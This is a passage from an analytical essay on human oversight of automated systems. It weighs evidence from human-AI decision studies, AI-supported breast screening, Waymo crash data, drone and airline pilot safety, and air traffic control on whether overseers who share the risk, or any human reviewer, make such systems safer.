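Recent work has tried to state the conditions more exactly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that oversight is effective if and only if all of them are met:

- *Causal power*: the overseer has a means of intervening that works.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and reduce it.
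- *Self-control*: the overseer is in charge of his own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for example.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer is motivated to do the job properly.

A stake directly supplies only the last of these. The Lion Air crew lacked epistemic access, and the Ethiopian crew eventually lacked causal power as well. The Tempe driver lacked self-control if her inattention was a lapse, or fitting intentions if it was a choice. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* adds that reviewers may lack the time or institutional support to challenge a system, and that someone needs the power to suspend it.

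The conditions also affect how much a stake helps. Suppose an overseer has the information he needs in 3 out of 10 dangerous cases and, when he has it, is motivated enough to act 7 times out of 10. He prevents 21% of the accidents. A stake that made him act whenever he had the information would raise this to 30%. If he had the information in 9 cases out of 10, the same stake would raise it from 63% to 90%. The stake therefore prevents three times as many additional accidents when the overseer is well informed, so the two views are less opposed than they first appear.

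Faas and colleagues also gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or to concentrate on borderline cases. They wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and how the AI had reached its grades, and to feel that they were contributing something. The workshops were small and explored what overseers want, so they provide little evidence of how many errors overseers would catch if they got it.

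In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth describes some overseers who complain of having too much to check and others who have so little to do that their attention and skills decline. These complaints call for nearly opposite remedies. He cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which those with a lot of AI output to oversee reported 12% more mental fatigue. Some described a "fog" that forced them to leave the computer. People who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. Threatening an exhausted reviewer might make him reread everything and tire even sooner.

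### Can a stake win the overseer what he needs?

Supporters of shared fate can reasonably reply that information and authority may partly result from having a stake. A pilot who could die will ask how the autopilot works, insist on practice and refuse to fly if she is not satisfied. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value the skill to take over, but the managers could still stop the operators from switching.

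The reply works best if the overseer knows what is missing, can ask for it before the emergency, and can refuse to work without it. Airline pilots are unusually well placed to do this because they have strong unions and skills that are hard to replace. Yet before the Lion Air crash, they could not have asked Boeing about MCAS because they did not know it existed. In November 2018, after the crash, the union for American Airlines' pilots confronted Boeing for not telling them about MCAS, according to a recording obtained by the Dallas Morning News. The pilots got a meeting and an explanation, but the MAX kept flying, and the Ethiopian aircraft crashed less than four months later.

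Overseers may also stop asking for help because the machine usually works. The NTSB points out that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. The Tempe driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Each uneventful trip gave her less reason to think she needed a second person in the car, although the danger remained.

A clerk has much less bargaining power than a pilot. He can ask for more time per file, but if his employer refuses, he must accept the job as it is or leave. If the employer responds to errors with harsher penalties, the clerks who best understand that they cannot catch the computer's mistakes have the strongest reason to leave. Those who stay will tend to be people who do not see the danger or cannot find other work. The penalties would therefore drive away some of the most careful clerks, whereas Taleb expects a stake to filter out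 careless people.

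## The view that the better or cheaper machine should decide alone

If a clerk cannot correct the computer, his employer could also let the computer decide alone. Supporters argue that this is often safer as well as cheaper. A person with a veto sometimes overrules the machine when it is right. People can be harmed while they wait for him, and if his fee makes the service too expensive for them, they get no decision at all.

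### Why a veto can add errors

Evidence that formulas can predict better than experts is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies on such questions as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well. Each study compared experts' judgments with the results of a formula that combined a few facts about the same cases. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies. The formula was more accurate in nearly half, and the two were roughly equal in about half. Experts were more accurate in eight, mostly when they had information that the formula lacked.

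Meehl accepted that a person with extra information should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that experts make too many such exceptions.

Suppose a machine gives yes-or-no answers and a reviewer reverses some of them. Each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong. Say the machine is right 73% of the time, and the reviewer reverses 20 of every 100 answers, of which 8 were wrong and 12 were right. Accuracy falls to 69%, even though the reviewer has some skill at spotting mistakes, since 40% of the reversed answers were wrong, compared with 27% of all the machine's answers. If the machine were right 95%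 of the time, half of the reversed answers would still have to be wrong for the reviewer to break even, and that is ten times the machine's overall error rate.

The bar is lower if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If wrongly stopping a benefit does nine times as much harm as wrongly paying it, a reviewer should block a stoppage whenever he sees more than a 1 in 10 chance that it is mistaken.

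The number of reversals in that example is invented, but the 73% and 69% come from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone scored 55%. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, including this one. All were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the pair beat the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But it did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a small effect.

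The average combines opposite results. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, but the pair beat both by 0.46 when the person was better alone. In a bird-identification task run by the same researchers as the hotel experiment, people scored 81%, the AI scored 73% and the pair scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In creative tasks such as writing, the pair seemed to do slightly better than either alone, but there were too few results to be sure. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference.

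Most of those systems were older AI that could classify things but not write. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also covered the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the pattern was much the same as in the earlier analysis, even though almost all the studies were new.

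Both analyses compare the pair with whichever side scored higher in the experiment. This is a demanding standard, because an employer may not know in advance which side that will be, and choosing the higher of two noisy scores slightly overstates that side's performance. The results support removing the person only where someone has already measured the machine working alone and found it better.

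### What waiting and paying cost

A comparison of accuracy assumes that everyone gets a decision either way. Suppose 1,000 people need a diagnosis. A machine's diagnosis checked by a doctor is right 95% of the time, but only 300 people can afford it. The other 700 guess, and half of them guess correctly, so 635 people in total get the right answer. If the machine alone is right 90% of the time and everyone can afford it, 900 do. Letting the 300 keep their doctor would raise this to 915, so the argument counts against requiring a doctor for everyone, but not against letting people pay for one.

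In a public service, a staff shortage can have the same effect as a high price. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes how a shortage of radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries. A woman who waits longer for a reading may also wait longer for treatment. Swedish researchers have tested how much of the reading can be left to software.

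### Breast screening with fewer readings

Their trial, MASAI, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

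This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Readings per woman fell from two to about 1.12. Every woman still had at least one reader, but roughly seven in eight had one instead of two.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false alarms. Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, so finding more is not automatically good. The main measure was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening found nothing and before her next one is due, or within two years if she has no more screenings.

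*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final result in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (82 and 93 cases). The researchers had decided in advance that the new method would pass if they could rule out a 20% rise. The result was compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method passed, but the result did not establish a fall. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

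The fall in interval cancers, even if it is real, is about 0.2 per 1,000 women, while radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European paper favours the view that the extra cancers were worth finding, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, although a harmless cancer would probably be small too.

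For a health service short of radiologists, the time saved may matter more than any of this. A million readings a year cover 500,000 women at two readings each, or about 890,000 at the trial's rate. On the trial's figures, the service would then find about 5,700 cancers a year instead of 2,500. But the extra women benefit only if the service invites them, and it could instead employ fewer radiologists.

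MASAI is much weaker evidence for removing the last reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the same software on past mammograms, and the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, the service would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. The service also could not simply call back every woman with the top score of 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of MASAI in which roughly 12% of the women had two readers, but radiologists called back only about 2%. The radiologists therefore did not call back most of the women with top scores.

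### Taxis with no driver

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

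Waymo produced these figures itself. For the human baseline, it used police crash records and mileage data from the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusted the human injury rate upward, because a federal estimate suggests that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The baseline covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and cars of all ages.

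Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average car mostly proves the value of automatic emergency braking, but braking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Emergency braking mainly prevents rear-end crashes, and Waymo's largest reduction was at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from the baseline. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent models driven by humans.

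The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported only 22% of them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* gives an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The study is still a preprint, and its mileage data had to come from Waymo.

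The baseline makes more difference within a single city. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS also averaged human drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where it operates most and where crashes are more common. That probably explains some of the gap, and Waymo's method seems fairer on this point.

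A harder problem is that the figures compare Waymo with the average driver, but Waymo replaces taxi drivers, who are probably sober and experienced. Waymo acknowledges that no public data allow a comparison with taxi drivers. The figures also do not compare a driverless Waymo with one that has a supervisor at the wheel. The Tempe crash suggests that someone who only watches might add little, but the crash rates do not show whether this is true. Waymo also still uses people, as its cars can ask a remote worker for information when they meet something unusual.

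### What a better average leaves out

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars, and if they run the same software, a single fault can affect all of them at once. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If a faulty update caused serious crashes in 55 cars, about 1.4% of the fleet, before anyone could stop the fleet, it would cancel that gain. The 271 million miles driven so far are weak evidence about this risk, because they were not separate tests of the next update.

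In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. *Data*, a newspaper article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, found no reported incidents there related to freeway construction. The suspension is an example of a sensible safeguard against a shared fault, because someone with the authority to stop every car was willing to use it early, which does not require a driver in each one.

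An average also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) stresses that crash comparisons depend on geography, operating conditions and the choice of baseline. Waymo's figures include little or no driving in snow and none on freeways. The miles covered are also too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because at the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over the same distance would have led to only about three.

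Updates to medical software raise a similar difficulty. A newer version of the software used in the MASAI trial gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. That is an improvement, but a hospital that installs the newer version is using software the trial did not test.

It also matters who chose the measure of success. Waymo counts crashes per mile, which leaves out a car that blocks a street without hitting anything. Infobae reports that worries about disrupted traffic are one reason some large cities have been reluctant to admit Waymo. It also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks dashboards like Waymo's can work as publicity that plays down awkward incidents. The MASAI researchers, who had public and charitable funding, chose to count the cancers that screening had missed, a measure that is harder to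 present favourably. Waymo does publish its data and methods, though, so outsiders can check its claims. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", but thinks the federal system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Some people would keep a human in certain decisions even if all these doubts disappeared. They think a human *ought* to pass a prison sentence or decide to fire a weapon, which is different from merely preferring something made by a human, such as hand-made furniture. The economist Daniel Susskind calls such constraints the "moral limits" to automation. Some hold that only a human can exercise moral judgment or be responsible for the result. Others think a defendant is owed judgment by a fellow human being.

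Susskind points out that these limits are only as firm as the reasons behind them. Someone who wants a human judge because human judges explain themselves better should change her mind if a machine learns to explain itself better. Someone who values human judgment for its own sake need not, but she has to accept any harm that results. If a human judge wrongly jailed 30 more people in every 1,000 than a machine would, she would have to defend the human judge to those 30. She could do so consistently, but her reason applies only if the judge really considers the case. A judge who signs whatever the computer recommends, as overseers under pressure often do, doesn't provide the human judgment that was supposed to justify the extra errors, and still falls short of the machine's full accuracy.

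### Whose costs fall

Removing the human reviewer is efficient in a sense that should matter to everyone if it lowers total harm, including errors, delays, the reviewer's time and the harm to people who go without a decision. But the *deployer*, the firm or public body that uses the system, may save money even if total harm rises.

Suppose a reviewer costs a firm $5 a case, and without him mistakes do an extra $8 of harm a case. If the firm pays $1 of that in compensation and its customers bear the other $7, removing him leaves the firm $4 better off but does a net $3 of damage. If the extra harm is only $3 and the firm again pays $1, the firm is still $4 better off, but the customers lose only $2, so removing him produces a net gain of $2. The customers could still fairly ask for a lower price. Because the firm saves $4 a case either way, whether the change is efficient overall or only for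 the firm cannot be judged from its accounts.

Let w be what the deployer saves per case by removing the reviewer, D the extra harm per case that results, and s the share of D that the deployer pays. The deployer gains whenever w > s × D, but the total cost, including harm to others, falls only when w > D. D also includes harm from delay and lack of access. If removing the reviewer lets people get help they would otherwise have gone without, D can be negative, and both conditions hold.

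This test requires that someone other than the deployer can check D, and that the machine is compared with the arrangement it would actually replace. MASAI does well on both requirements for replacing the second radiologist, but it did not test removing the first. Waymo probably passes for injuries on the city streets where it has driven, though D remains uncertain for deaths, freeways and a fault across the whole fleet. Michigan's fraud system clearly fails. The agency saved money by not reviewing its accusations, and people it wrongly accused lost wages and tax refunds as a result.

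## What aviation shows about pilots who share their passengers' fate

A driverless taxi has no driver to share the passenger's risk, and this does not seem to have made it more dangerous on city streets. Aviation has a longer record of people protecting others, some of whom share the risk and some of whom do not. An airline pilot can die in a crash along with her passengers, while military drone pilots and air traffic controllers work from the ground. Comparing these groups could help show whether having the pilot on board makes flying safer, but pilots on board also tend to have better equipment, a view out of the window and a colleague in the next seat, any of which could explain a difference attributed to shared fate.

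### Whether distance makes pilots careless

In single-pilot operations, an operator on the ground might look after several airliners and would take over if the pilot of one collapsed. Joslin, who teaches aeronautics at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, points out in the 2021 magazine article *Remote control* that this operator would decide how much risk to accept in an emergency but could not be hurt in a crash. He thinks this would affect the operator's decisions. In accident reports on uncrewed aircraft, he finds a "laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" that led to unnecessarily risky manoeuvres. He quotes a US military transcript in which the pilot remarks, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky."

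The transcripts are memorable but weak evidence. They all come from flights that crashed. Also, a flippant remark about an aircraft that is already falling does not show that the pilot took a risk he would have refused if he had been in the cockpit.

Joslin also reports that remote pilots fly less aggressively when a moving seat or cabin lets them feel what the aircraft is doing, though he does not name the studies. He suggests giving these pilots a "virtual shared fate", with vibration, engine noise and the smell of smoke.

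An experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics comes close to what he describes. Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues (2010), in *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*, put volunteers in a cabin on the end of a robot arm. The volunteers watched through the camera of a small quadcopter, steered it to a point about 3.5 metres away, and had to hold it inside a 3-centimetre box for three seconds. Four of the 16 could not do the task. When the cabin tilted with the aircraft, the other 12 moved the control stick 13% less with the real quadcopter and 22% less with a simulated one than when the cabin stayed still. The tilting did not make them faster with the real quadcopter, and it slowed them from 45 seconds to 60 with the simulated one.

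Smaller stick movements fit Joslin's description, but the volunteers had no more at stake in a tilting cabin than in a still one. They may have flown more gently because the tilt let them feel how the aircraft was moving, or because being thrown about is unpleasant. The researchers did not test whether anyone would take a dangerous shortcut. *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014) describes a later experiment with hovering tasks, which also measured performance and use of the stick. *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System with Integrated Motion Cueing* (Hing and Oh, 2008) had explored moving platforms because human error was a major cause of drone accidents. If virtual shared fate helps, it probably does so by giving the pilot information, since he still risks nothing.

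### Why drones crash more often

Remotely piloted aircraft crash far more often than crewed ones, according to figures collected in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a 2016 handbook chapter by Hobbs, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre. In numbers published in 2013, the US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for its remotely piloted aircraft and 4.4 for its crewed aircraft. It warned that the drone figure was probably too low because many accidents went unreported. Destroyed aircraft are harder to overlook, and in 2015 the US Air Force lost its MQ-9 Reapers, which are large armed drones, at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft.

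Both gaps are roughly tenfold, but drones and crewed aircraft differ in much more than where the pilot sits. Many drones used parts that no regulator had certified and lacked the backup systems of a crewed aircraft. A command sent by satellite can take a second or more to show its effect on the pilot's screen. Drone pilots cannot hear hail, smell a fire or feel turbulence, and one apparently did not know his aircraft was upside down. Some ground stations have badly designed controls. One pilot trying to lower the wheels shut down the engine instead, because the switches were next to each other.

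*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) reports that since 2001 the Air Force had also given its Predator drones less training time per flight hour than its other aircraft, about 17% as much as its transports and less than 4% as much as its fighters.

Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes, but their effects could multiply. If poor equipment tripled the accident rate, and delay, missing cues and limited training together tripled it again, there would be a ninefold gap between equally careful pilots. The Air Force's gap was 9.8 times, which would leave a difference of only about 8% for everything else, including the pilots' attitude. If the effects were smaller, attitude could explain more of the gap. The Reaper's loss rate had also fallen considerably by 2015, although its pilots were no closer to the aircraft than before.

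Losing a drone also differs from losing an airliner because no one is aboard. If the engine fails, the remote pilot may sensibly crash the drone somewhere deserted instead of trying to save it over a town. Before using a large drone to monitor wildfires in 2007, NASA picked out more than 280 places where it could come down. Some of the higher loss rate may therefore reflect good decisions about cheap aircraft. A remote pilot with passengers to protect would have a strong reason to decide differently, even though his own risk would be the same.

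Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2016), in *The Cognitive Challenges of Flying a Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, asked 23 remote pilots about hazards and errors they had experienced, and collected 90 incidents. The pilots described lost radio links, confusing displays and botched handovers between ground stations. They did not report indifference, though few pilots would volunteer it. One remote pilot saw another aircraft converging with his. The controllers did not know about it and its pilot had not noticed, so the remote pilot moved out of the way. The other pilot was probably on board and at risk, while the remote pilot could not have been hurt in the collision he prevented.

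Hobbs lists the effect of shared fate on pilots' decisions among the questions that still needed research. The accident rates cannot replace a good test, which would use identical aircraft and instruments, put only some of the pilots on board, and give all of them the same emergencies.

### Soldiers who wanted a pilot at risk

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) discuss their survey of about 450 American military personnel whose job on the ground was to direct air strikes or to observe for those who did. The main result, as quoted by Anderson and colleagues, was that almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and a strike might hit friendly troops. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that the respondents were "looking for pilots with skin in the game".

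The soldiers in these scenarios had most reason to fear a badly aimed bomb, which could fall short and kill them without harming the pilot above. A fighter pilot faces a different danger, that of being shot down. Her presence may still reassure the soldiers as a sign of commitment.

Anderson and colleagues, who include several drone pilots, object to how the researchers chose their sample. The researchers asked respondents to recommend other respondents, which tends to produce groups of like-minded people. Some respondents were observers not certified to direct a strike. Others may have been biased, because about half of the Marine Corps' strike controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft.

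The critics' stronger evidence is what troops did in combat. During the fighting in Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were close enough to friendly forces to endanger them, some within 25 metres. The Reaper carries a small missile that suits such strikes, so troops may have chosen the weapon without caring where the pilot sat. The strikes are still evidence against a deep distrust of remote pilots, at least by then. The survey ended in early 2015, before most of the fighting the critics describe.

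Others, including Askonas and Howard in War on the Rocks, thought the respondents knew too little about drones. Askonas and Howard added that drone pilots are emotionally involved in protecting troops. Macdonald and Schneider looked for an effect of experience and found only a small, statistically insignificant one. Respondents who had more contact with drone pilots were about twice as likely to prefer drones, but this could also have been chance (p = 0.11). The think tank CNAS (2018) emphasised the narrow view through a drone's camera, which better engineering could widen.

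Macdonald and Schneider say they studied perceptions and did not try to establish whether those perceptions were correct. They also deny that pilots should risk their lives to reassure anyone. Their survey is evidence about trust, which affects whether soldiers will call for a drone. Evidence about safety would have to come from a measure such as friendly casualties per strike, compared between drones and crewed aircraft at similar distances.

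### A pilot who meant to die

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 briefly left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and flew the Airbus into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The captain had as much at stake as anyone, but he could not reach the controls. He tried to break the door down, but airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the 2001 hijackings to keep attackers out.

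The co-pilot had concealed a mental illness from his employer. French investigators concluded in 2016 that he feared losing his right to fly and had no insurance against the loss of income. The threat of losing his licence, which was supposed to make him careful, gave him a reason to hide his illness.

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already did. A flight attendant would enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left to use the toilet. In 2016 EASA relaxed this and let airlines decide whether to keep the practice after assessing their own risks. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped it in 2017, arguing that it had not made flights safer and that opening the door more often created new risks. It is hard to say how often a flight attendant could have stopped a determined pilot, but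 one in the cockpit could at least have opened the door for the captain. The European Union later required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to give them access to support programmes, which reduce what pilots risk by admitting that they are ill.

Joslin draws a different lesson from the crash and suggests that someone on the ground could have prevented it by disabling the controls and flying the aircraft remotely. That would give the final say to a person who does not share the passengers' fate, because the person on board cannot be trusted. It would also give an attacker a new way to seize an airliner. Hobbs expected crashes like this one to speed up work on remote-control systems, but warned that researchers had only begun to examine their security.

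### Controllers who never leave the ground

Air traffic controllers have always protected passengers without sharing their fate. They hold licences, work limited hours, and speak on recorded channels, so a mistake can end their career. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, and controllers helped guide every flight in that period.

When controllers do fail, the causes look familiar. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The controller in Zurich was working two positions alone while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Part of his warning system was off for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend, while their cockpit's collision-avoidance device signaled them to climb. They followed the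 controller and descended, as did the cargo crew, who were following their own device.

Even if the controller had feared for his own life, he would still have had no colleague watching with him and no working alarm. Both crews had that fear, but it could not help them determine which instruction to follow. Aviation authorities later clarified that crews must obey the collision-avoidance device when it conflicts with a controller, and a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic company.

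In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people and ending the American safety record. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. The helicopter crew told him they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. He agreed, which left the job of preventing a collision to the crew, whose own lives were also at stake. They flew into the airliner's path, perhaps because they were looking at another aircraft.

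Air traffic controllers can protect passengers well without being at physical risk themselves. But the pilots they direct share the passengers' fate and can question or refuse an instruction that looks dangerous. A system run entirely from the ground would lose that check, so the controllers' example does not show that nobody in the system needs to be at risk.

### One pilot awake and one asleep

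*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the risk assessment for EASA mentioned earlier, examines extended minimum crew operations, in which the whole crew stays on board but one pilot would sleep for two hours or more, perhaps outside the cockpit. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. The Dutch and German aerospace research centres carried out the assessment, which does not necessarily reflect EASA's own view.

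The researchers compared this with normal two-pilot flying, one scenario at a time. They drew on interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two experiments in Airbus simulators. Several problems recurred:

- *Collapse*: In an older experiment that they cite, it took an average of 90 seconds for anyone to detect a simulated subtle incapacitation. They found no instrument that could match a colleague. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might come too late, and cargo flights may not have one.
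- *Fatigue*: In 80% of the crews in one simulator experiment, pilots reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period. Several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- *Waking up*: A person's thinking can stay impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. Most pilots in the simulator found it hard to stay out of an emergency for a fixed recovery period. If the cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has about 15 seconds to wake up, understand and put on a mask.
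- *Errors*: While dealing with a sick passenger, one lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to. Nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back.

The pilot flying alone would also have to stay strapped in, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

Some results were more favourable. Pilots in one experiment found the workload comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as without one. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part.

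The study concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the plan is dangerous. The researchers could not judge the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot because manufacturers had not supplied details of them. It is reasonable to leave the burden of proof with the manufacturers, because they want to change an arrangement that works and they hold the missing information.

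The efficiency case was also weak. The aim is to use fewer pilots on long flights, which now carry extra crew so that pilots can rest. But the researchers expected no economic benefit unless regulators let each crew work longer hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training. In the terms used earlier, w, the saving per flight, may be close to zero, in which case even a small increase in harm would be too much.

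### What the second pilot adds

These problems support the unions' argument from redundancy. They would be just as serious if neither pilot had a personal stake, and a pilot who already shares her passengers' fate cannot solve them by caring more about safety.

The point can be put in a simple formula. Let p be the chance that the pilot flying makes a dangerous error, and c the chance that someone else catches it in time. The risk that remains is

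p × (1 − c).

Suppose a pilot makes such an error on 1 flight in 10,000, and a colleague catches 9 errors out of 10. The remaining risk is 1 in 100,000. A lone pilot would have to become ten times as careful to match that, and fear of death is unlikely to make her that careful, because she already had it. The colleague's own stake matters a little, because it gives him a reason to pay attention and so helps him catch more errors. He catches fewer if both pilots are tired or have the same mistaken idea. If he catches only half, the remaining risk is 1 in 20,000.

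Accident records from small aircraft show the difference more clearly than the drone figures do, because all the pilots were on board. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data from 1980 to 1989. Pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and similar flights, causing 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airlines, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Airlines differ from charter firms in other ways, but the obvious reason for this result is that a second pilot could take over.

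Milder incapacitation is far more common. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, a figure that probably includes severe tiredness. At that rate, a lone pilot would have such an episode in about 1 in 200 solo periods of two and a half hours, with nobody there to notice. The estimate is rough because it relies on pilots' memories and their own judgment of what counts as incapacitation.

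If redundancy is what matters, the second overseer might not have to be a pilot on board. Since 2020 some small aircraft have carried Garmin's Autoland, which chooses an airport and lands the plane after a passenger presses a button. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engined aircraft in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure, though the two pilots aboard were conscious and had chosen to leave it in control. A remote pilot with good information, a reliable link and few other aircraft to watch might also cross-check decisions. The objection would then be that he might not notice a problem or be able to act on it, and engineers can work on both.

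### Air taxis without a pilot

Airliners still fly with two pilots. Makers of air taxis, small electric aircraft for short trips, differ on whether to have a pilot on board. The American firms Joby and Archer designed theirs for one pilot and four passengers. Wisk, which Boeing owns, is developing a four-passenger aircraft that flies itself under supervision from the ground. The aircraft made its first test flight in December 2025. China has gone furthest in removing the pilot. Its regulator certified EHang's two-seat EH216-S, which has no pilot on board, in October 2023, and licensed two companies to carry paying passengers in it in March 2025.

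None of these aircraft has flown enough passengers to provide a useful accident rate, but attitudes are easier to measure. AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* mentions a 2022 study in which professional pilots were more willing to fly near highly automated air taxis that had a pilot aboard. Student pilots in a newer survey did not care whether nearby drones had a remote pilot, but its author considers the result inconclusive. As with the soldiers, these attitudes may affect whether air taxis succeed, but they do not show which ones are safer.

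Putting a pilot at risk is also harder to justify in a small aircraft. In the earlier example of an airliner with 150 passengers, the pilot's presence had to reduce the chance of a fatal crash by only about 0.7% to save lives on average. With four passengers, it has to reduce the chance by more than 20%. The pilot also takes up one seat in five, which raises the fare, whereas an airliner pilot's seat and salary add little to each ticket. Regulators already accept single pilots in small aircraft partly because fewer people can die in them, and the same reasoning could lead them to accept having no pilot on board.

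## Experiments on whether a stake makes people check machines

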